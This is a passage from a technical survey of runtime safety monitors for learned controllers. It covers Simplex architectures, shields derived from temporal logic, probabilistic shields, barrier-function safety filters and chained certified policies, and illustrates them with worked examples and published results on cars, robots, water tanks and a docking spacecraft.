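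Damare and colleagues also attacked the network with an algorithm that makes small changes to its inputs. Starting from 100,000 states, the algorithm found five states in which the network, acting alone, broke the voltage limit. With the monitor in place, the voltage stayed within the limit every time. Ordinary testing could easily miss failures this rare, but the switching rule prevented them without anyone having to find them first. The guarantee still depends on premise 3. The model contains no noise, and they leave noise and other uncertainty to future work.

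### Black-Box Simplex

In Black-Box Simplex, a 2021 design, the backup policy may itself be a neural network or an optimisation program that nobody can verify in advance. The monitor instead checks individual command sequences from this policy and always keeps one checked sequence in store.

For the car, the stored sequence at the start could be "brake fully for six half-seconds", which takes the car from a speed of 3 to a stop. When the unverified policy proposes full acceleration, the following happens:

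1. The monitor predicts the state after that acceleration, which has a speed of 3.5.
2. The backup policy proposes a sequence from there, namely seven half-seconds of full braking.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence and finds that the car stops 0.25 metres short of the wall. It stores the new sequence in place of the old one and allows the acceleration.
4. Half a second later, the unverified policy proposes full acceleration again. This time the best available sequence, eight half-seconds of braking, would end 3.5 metres beyond the wall.
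5. The monitor rejects both the acceleration and the new sequence, and the car carries out the first command of the sequence already in store.

The induction now runs over stored plans. At every step the system has a checked sequence that begins at its current state, and it replaces that sequence only with another checked one. A poor backup policy makes the monitor reject more actions, but it can't make the system unsafe. The drawback is that the monitor has to simulate a whole recovery, rather than one step, at each decision.

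The stored sequence must also end in a state known to be safe forever, or it would only delay the crash. Miller and colleagues therefore classify Black-Box Simplex as safe only under the additional condition that the fallback can keep the system safe starting from any state that counts as safe.

In one case study of the design, neural networks plan the manoeuvres that keep groups of F-16s apart. The networks sometimes propose unsafe actions, but the system provably prevents collisions. In another case study, the backup plans for a team of robots come from model-predictive control, a method that repeatedly optimises the next few seconds of movement. It works well in practice but is hard to prove correct in advance, so it could not previously have served as a fallback.

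### When the fallback acts too often

The main objection to Simplex is that the fallback may end up in control most of the time. A monitor that always chose the fallback would be safe, but it would make the unverified policy pointless.

Some of this caution follows from the rule. The monitor checks whether the fallback could recover from the next state, even if the unverified policy could handle that state easily. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a system that has two safe states. The fallback can stay in the first forever but would fail from the second, while the unverified policy can move back and forth between them safely. The monitor blocks the first move to the second state, so the unverified policy never acts.

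The rest comes from approximation, since the certificate may cover only part of the region the fallback can handle, and a cautious prediction may include states the system would never reach. Miller and colleagues measured the effect in simulations of vehicles following a leader. They compared a monitor that calculates reachable states with one trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of time the unverified policy was in control, averaged over 100 random scenarios.

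| Scenario | Reachability monitor | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 19.5% | 65.3% |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 7.4% | 56.6% |
| The same, with an obstacle | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Aircraft among ground obstacles | 48.1% | 89.0% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 53.8% | 46.8% |

Neither monitor allowed a violation in these runs. The cruise-control result is the clearest evidence for the objection, because the reachability monitor used the fallback's true recoverable set and the fallback was still in control 80 per cent of the time. In the other scenarios that set was too hard to calculate, so the monitor checked only for collisions within a limited period. The figures from those scenarios therefore reflect how cautious the prediction was, rather than how much the Simplex rule itself limits the learned policy.

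The learned monitor gets one point for each step in which the unverified policy acts and a penalty if the system becomes unsafe. Later points count for slightly less, so a monitor can earn at most 200. In the cruise-control runs, the penalty is about 424 points, enough to cancel every possible gain even if the violation comes at the last step. Miller and colleagues prove that a monitor with the highest possible score is safe, provided a safe monitor exists.

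However, training doesn't necessarily find the highest possible score, and the learned monitor evidently hadn't found it in the two scenarios where the reachability monitor did better. For the trained networks themselves, 100 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 per cent. That is much weaker evidence than the induction gives, and everything else relies on these networks.

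A wheeled robot gives a smaller example of the cost. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a learned policy follows a path while a Simplex monitor keeps the robot within 0.9 metres of it. On one path the fallback never had to act, and the robot averaged 0.543 metres per second, nearly the same as the learned policy alone. On a square path the monitor did switch, and the robot lost speed. The certified region was small, and after a switch the fallback had to stay in control for 12.45 seconds. (A later section explains why designers impose such waiting times.)

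One remedy is to add a second fallback for situations that the first can't handle, as *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) does for a car that has to pull over. Another is to loosen the rule. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2022) checks short-term and long-term safety separately, and lets the vehicle briefly leave the long-term safe region as long as it is safe in the short term. During that time the induction no longer applies, and safety depends on getting the vehicle back into the region.

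### Proofs on demand

The certified region can also grow while the system runs. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025), the system starts with a small region and tries to extend it only when the unverified policy proposes an action that leads outside it. A program then tries to prove that the fallback would be safe from there. If the proof succeeds, the program adds the new states to the region and the action goes ahead.

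If the proof fails, the program can try to repair the fallback. In a small example, a quantity *x* must stay between −3 and 8, and the first certified region runs from −1 to 2. The unverified policy would raise *x* to 4, and the program proves that the fallback can keep *x* safe from there. At 6, the fallback would let *x* keep rising past the limit, so no proof is possible. The program searches for a short series of commands that leads back into the region, finds that two "down" commands are enough, and adds them to the fallback. One more repair extends the region to 8. The induction still holds after each step because the program adds states to the region only after proving that the fallback can keep them safe.

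Maderbacher and colleagues tested this on two connected water tanks, which must never fill above 0.8 metres. One unverified policy kept the inflow constantly high. The program soon had no proofs left to do, but the fallback still had to close the valve often because the tanks were nearly full. Proofs on demand can remove unnecessary interventions, but not the ones needed when a policy keeps heading for the limit.

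Their larger test used a simulated racing car on the Spielberg and Silverstone Formula 1 tracks. The fallback steers the car to the middle of the road and stops it. When the program added states in small portions, it needed 2,945 extensions, and the fallback acted only 123 times in 15,000 decisions, or seven and a half laps. With portions four times as large, the program needed only 803 extensions, but the fallback acted 268 times because proofs about larger sets of states failed more often. In the ten-lap tests, which started with a certified strip along the middle of the road, most of the proofs came early, and the number settled at about 40 per lap.

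An ordinary check took about 10 milliseconds on a desktop computer, and a new proof took up to a second. If that is too long, the fallback can act and the car can finish the proof later, for use on the next lap. Repairs are much slower: simulating ten laps with repairs took four hours for the Spielberg track and 18 hours for Silverstone. Maderbacher and colleagues therefore recommend making repairs in a simulator before the real system runs.

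The racing model also leaves out acceleration, so the car can change speed instantly. This removes the difficulty in the car-and-wall example, since a car that can stop instantly is safe anywhere in front of a wall. The results are good evidence that regions can grow where a policy needs them, but a real racing car would need a model with momentum, which would make both the proofs and the fallback harder to construct.

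### Checking the mission as well as the collision

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Runtime Safety Assurance for Learning-enabled Control of Autonomous Driving Vehicles*, apply the standard architecture to cars in traffic. Their system, Simplex-Drive, combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning with a fallback based on velocity obstacles, a method that rules out every velocity that would cause a collision if the surrounding cars held their course and speed. A verified component switches between the two. Chen and colleagues prove the design correct and report that in simulated lane changes in dense traffic it was always safe and lost no performance, even when the learned policy headed towards danger.

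That guarantee covers collisions, but a car can avoid every collision and still fail its task. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) gives the examples of a planner that skips a required checkpoint, enters a restricted area or chooses a route that needs more fuel than the car has. Its monitor simulates several steps ahead and accepts a command only if the car avoids collisions and can still complete its mission. Requiring mission completion extends the written constraint, which addresses premise 6.

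They injected such faults into a planner in a driving simulator and ran each method 108 times. Without a monitor, the car completed 44 per cent of its missions. An adapted version of Simplex-Drive also reached 44 per cent and detected none of the mission faults, which it was not designed to look for. The mission-level monitor raised the success rate to 73 per cent and cut the rate of restricted-area violations from 31 to 15 per cent. In a smaller test with a learned driving policy, the success rate rose from 28 to 75 per cent.

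The success rate rose from 52 per cent when the monitor simulated one step ahead to 72 per cent when it simulated four, but eight steps added almost nothing. In runs without faults, the monitor wrongly rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of acceptable commands. This rate varied with the number of steps simulated but followed no clear pattern, probably because the test was small.

The remaining failures are more troubling because the fallback acted in all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed but could not rescue any of them. In 24, the car also broke the driving safety limits. The monitor checks a fixed number of simulated steps and has no certified region to return to, so the objection to the monitor that let the car reach the wall applies here too. The fallback slows the car and keeps it in lane, which may avoid a crash but doesn't bring it closer to a missed checkpoint.

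The induction would also cover mission completion only if the fallback could complete the mission from every state in its certified region. This is possible for simple tasks. For example, an earlier Simplex design for a ground rover guaranteed that the rover would visit all its destinations within a set time.

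## Shields and safety filters: checking single actions

A shield checks each action that the unverified policy proposes and blocks or replaces only the unsafe ones. It allows an action if at least one policy could still keep to the rules afterwards, whereas a Simplex monitor allows an action only if one particular fallback policy could recover. Engineers therefore don't have to design a fallback in advance for a shield. They calculate the shield from a written rule and a model of the environment.

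Roderick Bloem and colleagues proposed shields in 2015 to enforce safety rules on a running system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to policies that learn by trial and error, which would otherwise discover that an action is dangerous only by trying it.

### Writing the rule in temporal logic

One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. The policy decides every second whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never run dry or overflow. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

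Temporal logic expresses such rules as formulas about a sequence of moments. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- X means "at the next moment", so "X closed" is true now if the valve is closed one second from now.
- G means "at every moment from now on", as in G(level < 100).
- F means "at some moment, now or later", as in F(level > 50).
- U means "until", as in "open U (level > 50)".

The rule for closing the valve is

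G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed)).

In words, whenever the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must also be closed two and three seconds from now. The sequence open, closed, closed, closed satisfies the formula, while open, closed, closed, open breaks it in the last second. A function of the water level alone couldn't express this rule, because the level doesn't show how long ago the valve moved. (A later section applies rules about the order of events to the tool calls of language-model agents.)

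Shields of this kind can enforce only safety rules, which are rules where any violation happens at a definite moment. A rule against overflow qualifies because a tank overflows at a definite moment. The formula F(level > 50) requires the level to exceed 50 eventually, so it is never violated at a definite moment, since a tank that is still half empty may fill up later.

### Solving the game between policy and environment

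Alshiekh and colleagues turn the rule into a shield as follows:

1. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a small machine that keeps track of whatever the rule depends on. For the tank, it records the valve's setting and how many more seconds the valve must keep it.
2. Engineers write a coarse model of the environment. It must include everything the real environment might do, but it can leave out anything that has no bearing on safety.
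3. The program combines the two into a game. In each round the environment makes any move that the model permits, and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken.
4. The program starts with all the states in which nothing has gone wrong and removes every state from which no action is certain to stay among the remaining ones. It repeats this until there is nothing left to remove. The states that remain form the winning region.
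5. In each winning state, the shield allows exactly those actions that lead to another winning state whatever the environment does.

Suppose the model measures the tank in whole litres. A tank at 98 litres whose valve must stay open for one more second could overflow, so the program removes that state. It then removes the state at 96 litres with two compulsory seconds left, because it could lead to the first. Opening the valve at 94 litres could lead to the second, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

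The game has 602 states, and the program built the shield in under a second. The game leaves out the policy's task, which is to save energy, and the heater's consumption, which depends on the water level in a way nobody knows beforehand. A shield can be small even when the task is complicated, as long as the safety rule depends on only a few quantities.

The winning region is the viability kernel of the coarse model, the largest safe set that any policy could achieve in it. This removes one cause of unnecessary caution in Simplex. In the two-state system that Miller and colleagues describe, the monitor blocks a harmless move because the fallback couldn't handle the second state, but a shield would allow the move. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields block an action only if, in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far, the action could lead to a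 violation whatever the agent did next.

The real environment may be milder than the modelled one, so a coarse model can still make the shield block actions needlessly. A wrong model is worse because it can leave the agent unprotected. The game counts any move outside the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work where the model holds. If a faulty valve let in 5 litres a second, a shield built for 2 litres would give no protection. The shield also needs to know the current state, and a later section covers what happens when perception is unreliable.

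### Offering safe actions or replacing unsafe ones

A pre-emptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield checks the action the policy has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. The post-posed version works with a finished policy that was not designed to work with a shield. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one instead of choosing a replacement itself.

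When a shield replaces an unsafe action during training, the trainer can punish the blocked action or credit it with the reward the replacement earned. If the blocked action gets the credit, the policy has no reason to avoid unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Even punishment doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid them, so the shield has to stay in place after training under either scheme.

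Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four simulated tasks. In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent, and in one it was also not allowed to stay on a bomb for more than two steps. Only the unshielded robots broke the rules. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no punishment found the best route on the larger grid.

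A shielded car learning to drive around a block never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In the Atari game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without changing the score. For the water tank, shielded and unshielded policies both became optimal, but the shielded ones took much less time.

These results show that safety during training need not slow learning. They provide less evidence about how hard it is to model a real environment, because the grid-world models were exact and the Seaquest shield read its inputs directly from the game's simulator.

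### Training under the shield or adding it afterwards

A designer who has a post-posed shield can train the policy without it and switch it on only at deployment. Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, measured what this costs. Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with sudden changes, such as a ball that falls and bounces. (They call training under the shield "pre-shielding" and adding it later "post-shielding". Other papers use the same two words for offering safe actions and replacing unsafe ones.)

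In one of their tasks, cruise control, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without hitting it. The table gives the average cost, where lower is better, and the average number of times the shield intervened. When the shield blocks an action, there may be several safe replacements, so they also tried different ways of choosing one.

| When the shield was active | Choice of replacement | Cost | Interventions |
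|---|---|---|---|
| During training and afterwards | – | 6,912 | – |
| Only afterwards | At random | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Only afterwards | Lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Only afterwards | Fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |

The policy trained under the shield had a cost 39 per cent below the random-replacement baseline. A policy trained without the shield may learn a plan that depends on unsafe actions, and the rest of that plan no longer fits once the shield blocks them. Training under the shield searches for the best plan among the safe ones from the start, and it doesn't explore states the policy will never enter. Choosing better replacement actions reduced the cost by only about 5 per cent, which suggests that most of the loss comes from the plan itself.

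They also tried doing without a shield and punishing violations during training. Larger penalties made the policies safer but never guaranteed safety.

Shields built from sampled simulations don't come with a proof of safety. Calculating every state that a hybrid system might reach is often infeasible, so the sampling method divides the states into small cells and simulates each action from a few points in each cell. It can miss a dangerous outcome between those points. In tests on a bouncing ball, a shield built with two points per dimension and a coarse grid allowed an unsafe run. Tests with more points found no unsafe runs, even though the policy acted at random, which tests a shield harder than a trained policy would. For cruise control, the estimated chance of a safe run was at least 99.9995 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. A method that does give a proof took 41 hours to build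 a shield for the ball, compared with 19 minutes for the sampling method.

### When a small probability of harm is acceptable

The shields described so far block every action that could lead to harm, however unlikely the harm is. On a slippery floor or in gusty wind, that may rule out nearly every useful action. A natural remedy is a shield that keeps the total risk below a threshold, such as a 5 per cent chance of a crash.

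In a Markov decision process (MDP), each action leads to various next states with given probabilities. A shield for an MDP is safe if the risk stays within a threshold whatever policy the shield supervises. It is maximally permissive if it never changes an action of a policy that would have met the threshold anyway. Classical shields, which have a threshold of zero, are attractive because they are both. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any threshold between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with only five states in which no shield is both.

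Their example starts with an even chance that sends the agent into a left or a right branch. Each branch offers a careful action, which is harmless, and a reckless one, which is certain to cause harm. The threshold is 0.5. An agent that doesn't choose at random can have four policies:

| Action in the left branch | Action in the right branch | Total risk | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
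| Careful | Careful | 0 | Yes |
| Reckless | Careful | 0.5 | Yes |
| Careful | Reckless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Reckless | Reckless | 1 | No |

Suppose chance sends the agent left and it proposes the reckless action. It may be following the safe policy that is reckless only on the left, so a maximally permissive shield must allow the action. For the same reason, the shield must also allow the reckless action on the right. It therefore never stops an agent that is reckless in both branches, and harm is certain. If the shield blocks either action, it interferes with a safe policy.

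The risk depends on what the agent would do in both branches, but the shield observes only the branch that occurs. A longer memory doesn't help, because the history doesn't show what the agent would have done in the other branch.

### Why the δ-shield gives no guarantee

The usual practical solution is the δ-shield. At each step, it compares the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from the current state with the lowest risk achievable after the proposed action. The shield blocks the action if δ times the second risk exceeds the first. With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk.

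Heck and colleagues show the flaw with two choices in a row. Each choice offers a detour that adds no risk and a shortcut with a 10 per cent chance of harm. A further, unavoidable 10 per cent chance of harm follows the second choice. The lowest achievable risk is therefore 0.1 at both choices. Taking one shortcut raises the risk to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. That is less than double the minimum, so the shield allows the shortcut both times. An agent that takes both shortcuts has a total risk of 0.271, which exceeds a threshold of 0.2 even though either shortcut alone would stay below it.

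With ten such choices in a row, the shield would still allow every shortcut, and the total risk would be about 69 per cent. The shield compares each action with the present state and does not track the risks already taken. Raising δ above about 0.53 would block every shortcut, including those that are safe on their own, and no value of δ would allow one shortcut and then block the next.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

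Since no shield can have both properties in full, Heck and colleagues propose several that keep one of them and part of the other.

An optimistic shield keeps a running total of the extra risk the agent has taken. Each step adds the probability of having reached that point times the amount by which the chosen action raises the lowest achievable risk. The shield allows actions until the total would exceed an allowance, which is the threshold minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. This in effect assumes that the agent would have behaved as safely as possible everywhere else. In the two-branch example, being reckless on the left adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which just fits the allowance, and so does being reckless on the right. The shield never interferes with a safe policy, but it also lets through the policy that is certain to cause harm.

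A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy possible, and allows risky actions only once that total is large enough. In the example, it blocks the reckless action on both sides. It guarantees that the threshold is met, but in experiments it was about as restrictive as a classical shield.

A saturated shield also guarantees the threshold, but allowing any policy beyond those it already permits would make it unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield permits recklessness only on the left, another only on the right, and a third on each side with a probability of up to one half. None is best in general, so somebody has to decide which safe policies matter most.

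Heck and colleagues approach a saturated shield step by step because they have no algorithm that produces one directly. They start with a classical shield and a record of the actions the agent has attempted. They add a recorded action to the permitted ones only if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the threshold. The order matters because adding a useless action early can make a useful one fail this test later.

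The shield can also grow while the agent is in use, but only between runs. If it grew during a run in the two-branch example, it would allow the reckless action in whichever branch came up, and harm would again be certain.

The following results use a threshold of 0.2 and are for a simulated delivery drone that pursues its reward without regard for safety. They include an additive version of the δ-shield because the original allows no risk where the lowest achievable risk is zero, as it was in all the tests.

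| Shield | Risk | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% |
| Classical | 0 | 21% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.240 | 100% |
| Built between runs | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built from a record | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built from a record, ignoring history | 0.054 | 24% |

The δ-shield had no effect here. All three new shields met the threshold, and the two that use history allowed roughly 2.6 and 3.2 times as many actions as the classical one. The shield that ignores history allowed only slightly more than the classical one. On a larger map, the δ-shield happened to do better than all of them, allowing 92 per cent of actions at a risk of 0.139, compared with at most 74 per cent for the safe shields. Its design didn't guarantee that result, and a user couldn't have known in advance on which of the two maps it would do well. The safe shields need plenty of data, though most came close to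 their best performance after 40,000 construction steps.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

All these calculations require the exact probability of every outcome, which designers rarely know. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate each probability from samples and give it a confidence interval. If an action caused no crashes in 100 trials, for instance, the best estimate of its crash risk is zero, but a 95 per cent interval extends to about 3.6 per cent. Their shield uses the worst values in the intervals, so it keeps the real system within the risk threshold with a chosen confidence, which was 95 per cent in their tests.

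They compared the robust shield with one that treats the best estimates as exact. That shield often earned high rewards but frequently exceeded the permitted risk when it had few or moderately many samples. The robust shield stayed within the limit. When data were very scarce, the intervals were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the threshold. With more samples, the robust shield's rewards approached those of a shield given the true probabilities. They checked each policy on only 15 runs at a time, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the tests are.

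They also prove that, under mild assumptions, their shield can allow every safe policy of the uncertain model. This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because their shield gets information that the others don't. The agent has to state how it divides its remaining risk allowance among the possible next states. In the two-branch example, it would have to do this before the chance event, perhaps by assigning all the risk to the left branch. The shield would then allow the reckless action on the left and block it on the right. The drawback is that this shield can't simply be added to a finished policy that wasn't designed to make such commitments.

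### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A physical machine's actions, such as applying braking force, usually vary continuously, so a monitor can adjust an action slightly instead of replacing it. A safety filter computes the smallest change that keeps the system in its safe set. The most common kind uses a control barrier function, which is a barrier function *h* for which some available action can always keep *h* from falling too fast.

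If the policy proposes an action *u*, the filter solves the following problem at every moment:

minimise (*u*′ − *u*)², subject to (rate of change of *h* under *u*′) ≥ −*k* · *h*,

where *u*′ must be an action that the machine can carry out. The constant *k* sets how quickly the system may approach the edge of its safe set. For many machines, the rate of change of *h* depends linearly on the action. The problem is then a quadratic programme, which standard software solves quickly enough for real-time control.

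For the car driving at a wall, *h* is −2*x* − *v*², and it changes at a rate of −2*v*(1 + *u*′). While the car moves forward, the condition therefore becomes

*u*′ ≤ −1 + *k* · *h* / (2*v*).

Suppose *k* = 1 and the policy always proposes full acceleration. At 8 metres from the wall and a speed of 3, *h* is 7, and the filter reduces the acceleration from 1 to about 0.17. At 6 metres and the same speed, *h* is 3, and the filter applies half braking. At the edge of the safe set, where *h* is 0, the filter allows only full braking. Full braking satisfies the condition everywhere in the safe set, so there is always at least one action the filter can choose.

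The Simplex monitor in the earlier example let the car accelerate fully and then braked as hard as possible half a second later. The filter intervenes sooner and more gently. The policy still controls everything that doesn't affect *h*, and designers don't need a rule for when to hand control back to it. Hobbs and colleagues cite these smooth, minimal corrections as one reason runtime assurance is becoming more popular.

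The filter needs an explicit formula for *h* that accounts for the machine's real limits, whereas a Simplex monitor can often simulate its fallback instead. If *h* is poorly chosen, some states may have no available action that satisfies the condition.

The condition also applies only to a single instant, but a computer holds each command until its next decision. Suppose *k* is 2, the car is 7.65 metres from the wall at a speed of 3, and the filter acts every half second. Then *h* is 6.3, the limit on *u*′ is 1.1, and the filter allows full acceleration. Half a second later the car is 6.025 metres from the wall and needs 6.125 metres to stop. A faster computer, a smaller *k*, or the Simplex check on the predicted state would have prevented this.

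Finally, the safe action closest to the proposed one isn't necessarily a good one. If a policy keeps steering at an obstacle, the filter may hold the machine in front of the obstacle indefinitely. A fallback policy at least carries out a complete manoeuvre that engineers have studied as a whole.

### Switching the shield on only where the policy needs it

A complicated shield can take far longer to run than the policy it supervises. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) found that shielding every decision made a simple navigation policy 31 to 40 times slower, although the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the policy's actions.

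The shield was necessary because none of the hundreds of policies the researchers analysed was safe everywhere. They had trained more than 250 policies for the task and selected the five best, which reached their targets about 95 per cent of the time and had no collisions in 100 random trials. A formal check still found situations in which each of the five would hit a wall.

Their solution is to verify as much of the policy as possible beforehand and to shield only the rest:

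1. A sampling program divides the policy's possible inputs into regions and estimates which are safe.
2. The verifier Marabou checks the regions that look safe. If it finds a single unsafe input, the region counts as unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe regions, of which there were about 60,000, into fewer and larger ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which costs time but not safety.
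4. An optional step rewrites the merged regions as a compact logical formula.
5. While the system runs, the shield is active only when the current input lies in one of the unsafe regions.

In the navigation task, the shield was active for 29 to 45 per cent of decisions, and the slowdown fell to a factor of 13 to 22. Verification took about two hours per policy. Corsi and colleagues left out step 4 in these tests because checking the formula was slightly slower than checking the regions themselves.

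In a second task, with a robot that relied on its own sensors, the slowdown fell from about 4.5 times to between 1.5 and 3.6 times. This faster system has only a probabilistic guarantee, because the researchers skipped the formal verification to save time and relied on the sampling estimates.

The approach also makes the monitor less independent of the policy. The regions are verified for one particular network, so engineers who retrain it have to verify it again, whereas with an ordinary shield they could change the network freely.

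### Shields for rules that change

Every shield described so far enforces a rule fixed in advance. A robot exploring an unknown building, however, discovers obstacles as it moves, and each new obstacle adds a rule. Calculating a new shield on the spot takes time, and preparing one for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible, because a field of view divided into 400 squares has 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

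Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, prepare one shield for each square that might contain an obstacle. When the robot detects several obstacles, a program combines the corresponding shields and keeps only the actions that all of them allow. But two shields may both allow an action that leads to a state where one allows only a left turn and the other only a right turn. The program therefore also removes every action that could lead to such a dead end, and repeats this until no such actions remain.

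Preparing the shields took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on how finely the shields divided the space. Combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than calculating a new shield. That may still be too slow, since the simulated robot makes a decision every 0.1 seconds.

Changing shields is risky because the robot's current state may not be safe under the new one. Corsi and colleagues treat everything outside the field of view as an obstacle, so each shield can keep the robot inside the area it has already seen. The robot keeps using the old shield until a new one covers its current state. They prove that the robot then always has a safe action, provided the obstacles don't move. In the simulations, the robot sometimes got stuck, remaining safe but making no further progress.

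## Choosing among several policies with different certified regions

A single certified region is often too small for a whole task. Several regions can cover the task together if each policy brings the system to a state where another certified policy can take over. The monitor picks a policy whose certified region contains the current state. The designers have to show that the handovers lead to the goal and decide what happens in a state that no region covers.

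### A juggling robot with eleven policies

Roboticists call this approach sequential composition. Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek (1999), in *Sequential Composition of Dynamically Dexterous Robot Behaviors*, tested it on a robot arm that bats a ping-pong ball with a flat paddle. The arm had to catch a ball thrown into one side of its workspace and bring it to rest on the paddle at a set point on the other side. A thin beam separated the two sides. The arm could pass only under the beam and the ball only over it, so the robot had to hit the ball across instead of carrying it.

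None of the robot's policies could do all of this. A juggling policy keeps the ball bouncing above one chosen point, and it works only if the ball starts near enough to that point and isn't moving too fast. One policy "prepares" another if its goal lies inside the region where the other works. Burridge and colleagues used this relation to put the policies in order, working backwards from the task:

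1. The list starts with the policy that achieves the final goal, which here is holding the ball still at the set point.
2. Next come all the policies that prepare the first one, then the policies that prepare those, and so on.
3. While the robot runs, it goes through the list from the top and uses the first policy whose region contains the ball's current state.

Each policy moves the ball towards its own goal, which lies in the region of a policy higher up the list. The ball can't leave a region while that region's policy is in control, so control never passes back down. The list is finite, so the ball must reach the final goal from any starting state in any of the regions.

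The robot chooses its policy by the ball's current state instead of following a fixed plan. If somebody knocks the ball away, the robot uses whichever policy covers the new state, and after a lucky bounce it can skip several policies.

The arm used nine policies for juggling, one for catching and one for holding. A juggled ball bounces too high to hold, so the catching policy first has to take most of the energy out of it. The region from which the robot could hit the ball over the beam was small, and in successful runs the robot spent an average of 9.8 of the 17.6 seconds waiting for the ball to enter it.

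The robot succeeded in 49 of 60 trials with carefully thrown balls. In five of the failures the ball strayed out of every region while crossing the beam, and in the other six the robot lost it between catching and holding. The argument for the chain is sound, but it rules out these failures only if the regions really do hold the system, and Burridge and colleagues had no proof that theirs did. They estimated most of the regions with a simulator, and used experiments for the ones near the beam because the real ball's motion differed too much from the simulation there.

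### Chaining certificates for a docking spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues supply that missing part by giving every policy in the chain a formally verified reach-while-avoid certificate *V*, which falls at every step until the spacecraft reaches its goal. They build the chain outwards from the docking point:

1. They train and verify a first policy, π₀, with a certificate *V*₀, for a small starting area. At this stage they may count some harmless states as unsafe, because a policy that avoids too much still avoids the real dangers.
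2. They choose a larger starting area, a smaller unsafe set, or both, and train a second policy, π₁, with a certificate *V*₁. This policy doesn't have to dock. Its goal is any state where *V*₀ is at most its threshold β₀, or the docking region itself.
3. They repeat this, always using the region covered by the last certificate as the next policy's goal.
4. They stop when the starting area and the unsafe set are those of the original task.

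When the spacecraft sets off, the monitor picks the lowest-numbered policy whose starting area contains the craft's state. That policy stays in control until it reaches its goal. Then the next lower-numbered policy takes over, and this continues until the craft docks.

The chain must end because each certificate guarantees that its policy reaches its goal in a finite number of steps, and the policy's number drops by one at each handover. Five policies therefore allow at most four handovers. The craft stays safe throughout because every policy avoids at least the states that are actually unsafe.

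The handovers work because a certificate's guarantee holds from every state where *V* is at most β, not just from the starting area. These states include ones in which the craft is already moving, so π₁ can hand over mid-manoeuvre as long as *V*₀ is low enough at that moment.

The simulated craft weighs 12 kilograms, and its thrusters can push with up to 1 newton in each direction. Its speed limit is 0.2 metres per second at the docking point and slightly higher further away. Within the 12-hour limit, a single certificate covered a starting area at most 6 metres across (from −3 to 3 metres in each direction). The table shows the longest chain, which covered an area 22 metres across.

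| Policy | Starting area, in each direction | Total time so far | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | −3 to 3 m | 1.0 hours | 2 of 5 |
| π₁ | −5 to 5 m | 1.8 hours | 5 of 5 |
| π₂ | −7 to 7 m | 2.5 hours | 5 of 5 |
| π₃ | −9 to 9 m | 3.6 hours | 5 of 5 |
| π₄ | −11 to 11 m | 5.7 hours | 5 of 5 |

The last square is more than 13 times as large as the first. The times are for the fastest of five runs at each stage, so reaching them requires starting five runs at once and continuing with the first to finish. With an average run at the last stage, the total is 7.7 hours.

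The ten networks (with layers of 20 neurons for the policies and 30 for the certificates) contain only about 8,400 learned numbers in total. Chaining widened the certified region without requiring a larger network. Every stage has the same four state variables, so the results don't show that chaining would help with a robot that has 50.

Mandal and colleagues also have no general method for choosing the intermediate areas, although the choice affects how long a chain takes. Chains that ended with an area 12 metres across took between 2.7 and 5.2 hours, depending on the steps in between. Each policy could have a larger goal that includes the regions of all the earlier certificates, not only the last one. But the verifier would then have to analyze more and more networks at once, which quickly requires too much computation.

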